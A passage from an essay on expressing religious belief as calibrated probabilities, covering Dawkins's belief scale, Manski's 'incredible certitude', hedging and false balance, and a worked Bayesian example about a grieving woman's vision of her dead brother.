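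Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that members write down their own judgments before discussing them. A Bible study group or a sceptics' society could do the same.

### Dawkins's seven steps

In *The God Delusion* (2006), the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed a seven-step scale for belief in God. The "strong theist" at step 1 gives God's existence a probability of 100% and says, in the psychologist Carl Jung's words, "I do not believe, I know." The "de facto theist" at step 2 thinks God's existence very probable but not certain, and someone at step 3 leans towards belief. Step 4 is a probability of 50%, and steps 5, 6 and 7 mirror steps 3, 2 and 1 for disbelief. Dawkins argues in the book that God almost certainly does not exist, which belongs at step 6.

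The scale treats belief and disbelief alike and, unlike a simple choice between "theist" and "atheist", separates certainty from near certainty. But steps 2 and 6 each cover a wide range of confidence. Someone who is 95% confident that God exists and someone who is 99.9999% confident would both be de facto theists, at step 2, though their odds differ by a factor of more than 50,000.

The scale also mixes credence with conduct. A de facto theist lives "on the assumption that he is there", so the woman who committed herself to Christianity at 40% would fit step 2 by her conduct and step 5 by her credence. A single number for "God" doesn't distinguish credence in a perfectly good creator from credence in other kinds of designer. People also can't use the scale to show how much evidence they have or that their credence is a range. An agnostic whose range is 5% to 80% would have to choose a step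 at random.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, quoted on a page from EPFL, a Swiss university, suggested a looser scheme in which people who find theism's probability close to one call themselves theists, those who find it close to zero atheists, and those in between agnostics. An explanation is nearly always more useful than a label, and Smart said that people in borderline cases should explain themselves more fully. He compared them to a middle-aged man who isn't sure whether he counts as bald.

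### Too exact, too certain or too vague

Giving an exact probability that God exists can suggest a precision that nobody has, but "roughly a third" or "between 20% and 60%" largely avoids this. More than half of the answers in Kucharski's quiz were multiples of ten, so people are used to round numbers and are unlikely to mistake 30% for a measurement. Andreadis and colleagues found that in 10 of 12 groups, most people preferred to be given medical risks as numbers, either alone or with words.

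A listener who isn't given a number has to guess the speaker's confidence from their manner, and may guess badly. In 2005 a survey asked experts how likely a strain of bird flu was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Issues in Science and Technology reports that public health experts mostly said about 10%, while technology experts gave higher figures. This was probably because the technology experts saw how worried the health experts were and assumed the danger was likely. Similarly, a father who thinks hell is only 10% likely to exist may dread it enough to warn his children about it often, and so sound certain that it exists.

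Some speakers go wrong by leaving out the uncertainty. The economist Charles Manski calls this "incredible certitude", meaning certainty that the evidence can't support. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) is mostly about official forecasts. In 2010, for example, the US Congressional Budget Office predicted that a health care law and a companion bill would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. But Manski also cites religious dogma as an extreme case, and describes "dueling certitudes" in which people of different faiths are each certain of doctrines that can't all be true. A confident atheist's view would also conflict with these doctrines.

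Manski considers several excuses for overstating certainty. One is that the public can't cope with uncertainty, but he finds little evidence that this is true of people in general. Another is that shared certainties help a group act together. Creeds may partly serve this purpose, since people can say "Amen", or answer "absolutely certain" on a survey, to express loyalty. But a teenager who asks her mother after the service whether any of it is true is asking for an estimate, so the creed is a poor answer.

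Heavy hedging can be just as misleading. Kent complained about writers who use "apparently" and "seems" to avoid making a judgment that anyone could hold against them. "We can't rule it out" has the same fault, because we can say it of almost anything. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that prayer cured a patient's infection and a 999 in 1,000 chance that the antibiotics did. If she says only that she can't rule out a miracle, and a faith healer says he is sure of one, the family may well side with the healer. Issues in Science and Technology warns that overstated claims can push aside advice that is too hesitant.

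A reporter who writes "Some say the statue wept, while others blame a leaking pipe" creates false balance, because readers will assume the two explanations are about equally good. It would be fairer to add that a plumber found the leaking pipe directly behind the statue's eyes. The opposite mistake is to report a question that divides informed people as if only cranks held one of the views. A reporter can avoid both mistakes by stating how well the evidence supports each view and how far the experts agree.

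Wording can also affect how an accurate probability comes across. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, and advise authors to consider giving both. "There's a 5% chance of an afterlife" may sound hopeful, while "I'm 95% sure that death is the end" sounds bleak. Helen can give both figures in one sentence.

### Two answers to a friend who reports a vision

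Nadia's brother died in the spring. She tells two friends that she woke one night and saw him sitting on her bed. He said he was at peace and had left her a letter in his old atlas. She has not looked for it yet. She asks each friend whether it was really him.

Grace is 90% confident that people survive death, and Oliver is 5% confident. Both are sure that Nadia is honest and had the vision she describes, so the only question is whether her dead brother caused it. Suppose they agree, using invented figures, that natural causes such as grief and half-waking dreams would give 10% of bereaved people a vision like hers, and that the dead, if they survive, would appear to another 5%.

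For Grace, the chance of a real visit is 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5%, against 10% for a natural vision, so her credence that it was him should be 4.5/14.5, or 31%. For Oliver, the chance of a real visit is 0.05 × 5%, or 0.25%, so his credence should be 0.25/10.25, or about 2.4%. If the 5% figure for real visits could be anything from 2% to 10%, Grace's credence could be anywhere from about 15% to 47%, and Oliver's from about 1% to 5%.

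They can test this by looking for a letter in the atlas. They think there is a 50% chance of finding one if her brother really came, since Nadia may have misheard him, and a 1% chance if he did not. Nadia has also just started taking some tablets. If these turned out to cause such visions in half of all patients, the natural explanation would be much more probable.

| Credence that it was her brother | Grace | Oliver |
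|---|---|---|
| On Nadia's account alone | 31% | 2.4% |
| If the letter is in the atlas | 96% | 56% |
| If there is no letter | 19% | 1.2% |
| If the tablets cause visions (before anyone checks the atlas) | 8% | 0.5% |

Grace might say: "I'm sure you saw him, and I believe we live on. I don't know that this was him, though. I'd say about 30%, and anything from 15% to 50% seems reasonable to me. I've only got your account of one night, and I don't really know how often people see someone they've lost. If the letter is there, I'll be almost sure it was him. If it isn't, I'd go down to about 20%, and lower still if those tablets cause visions."

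Oliver might say: "I believe you about what you saw, but I don't think it was him. I'd put the chance at about 2%, or 5% at most. That comes mainly from what I already thought about death, which I've read a fair amount about. I know very little about that night. But I hope you'll look in the atlas. If there's a letter, I'd think it slightly more likely than not that he was there, and I'd have a lot of rethinking to do. If the tablets cause visions, I'd put it under 1%."

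Grace is 90% confident of an afterlife, so she could easily have said "Of course it was him". But she is only 31% confident that it was, because most of her doubt is about this particular vision. Oliver could have said "It was a dream" with little exaggeration, but Nadia would not have learned that a minute with the atlas could change his mind. He also should not say "Who knows?" to be kind, since he is about 98% confident that it was not her brother.

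Nadia may not want percentages so soon after the funeral. Grace could say "I hope so, but I'm not sure", and Oliver could say "I don't think so, but I'm glad he said he was at peace." But if Nadia were about to pay a medium her savings to bring him back, they should both tell her their percentages.
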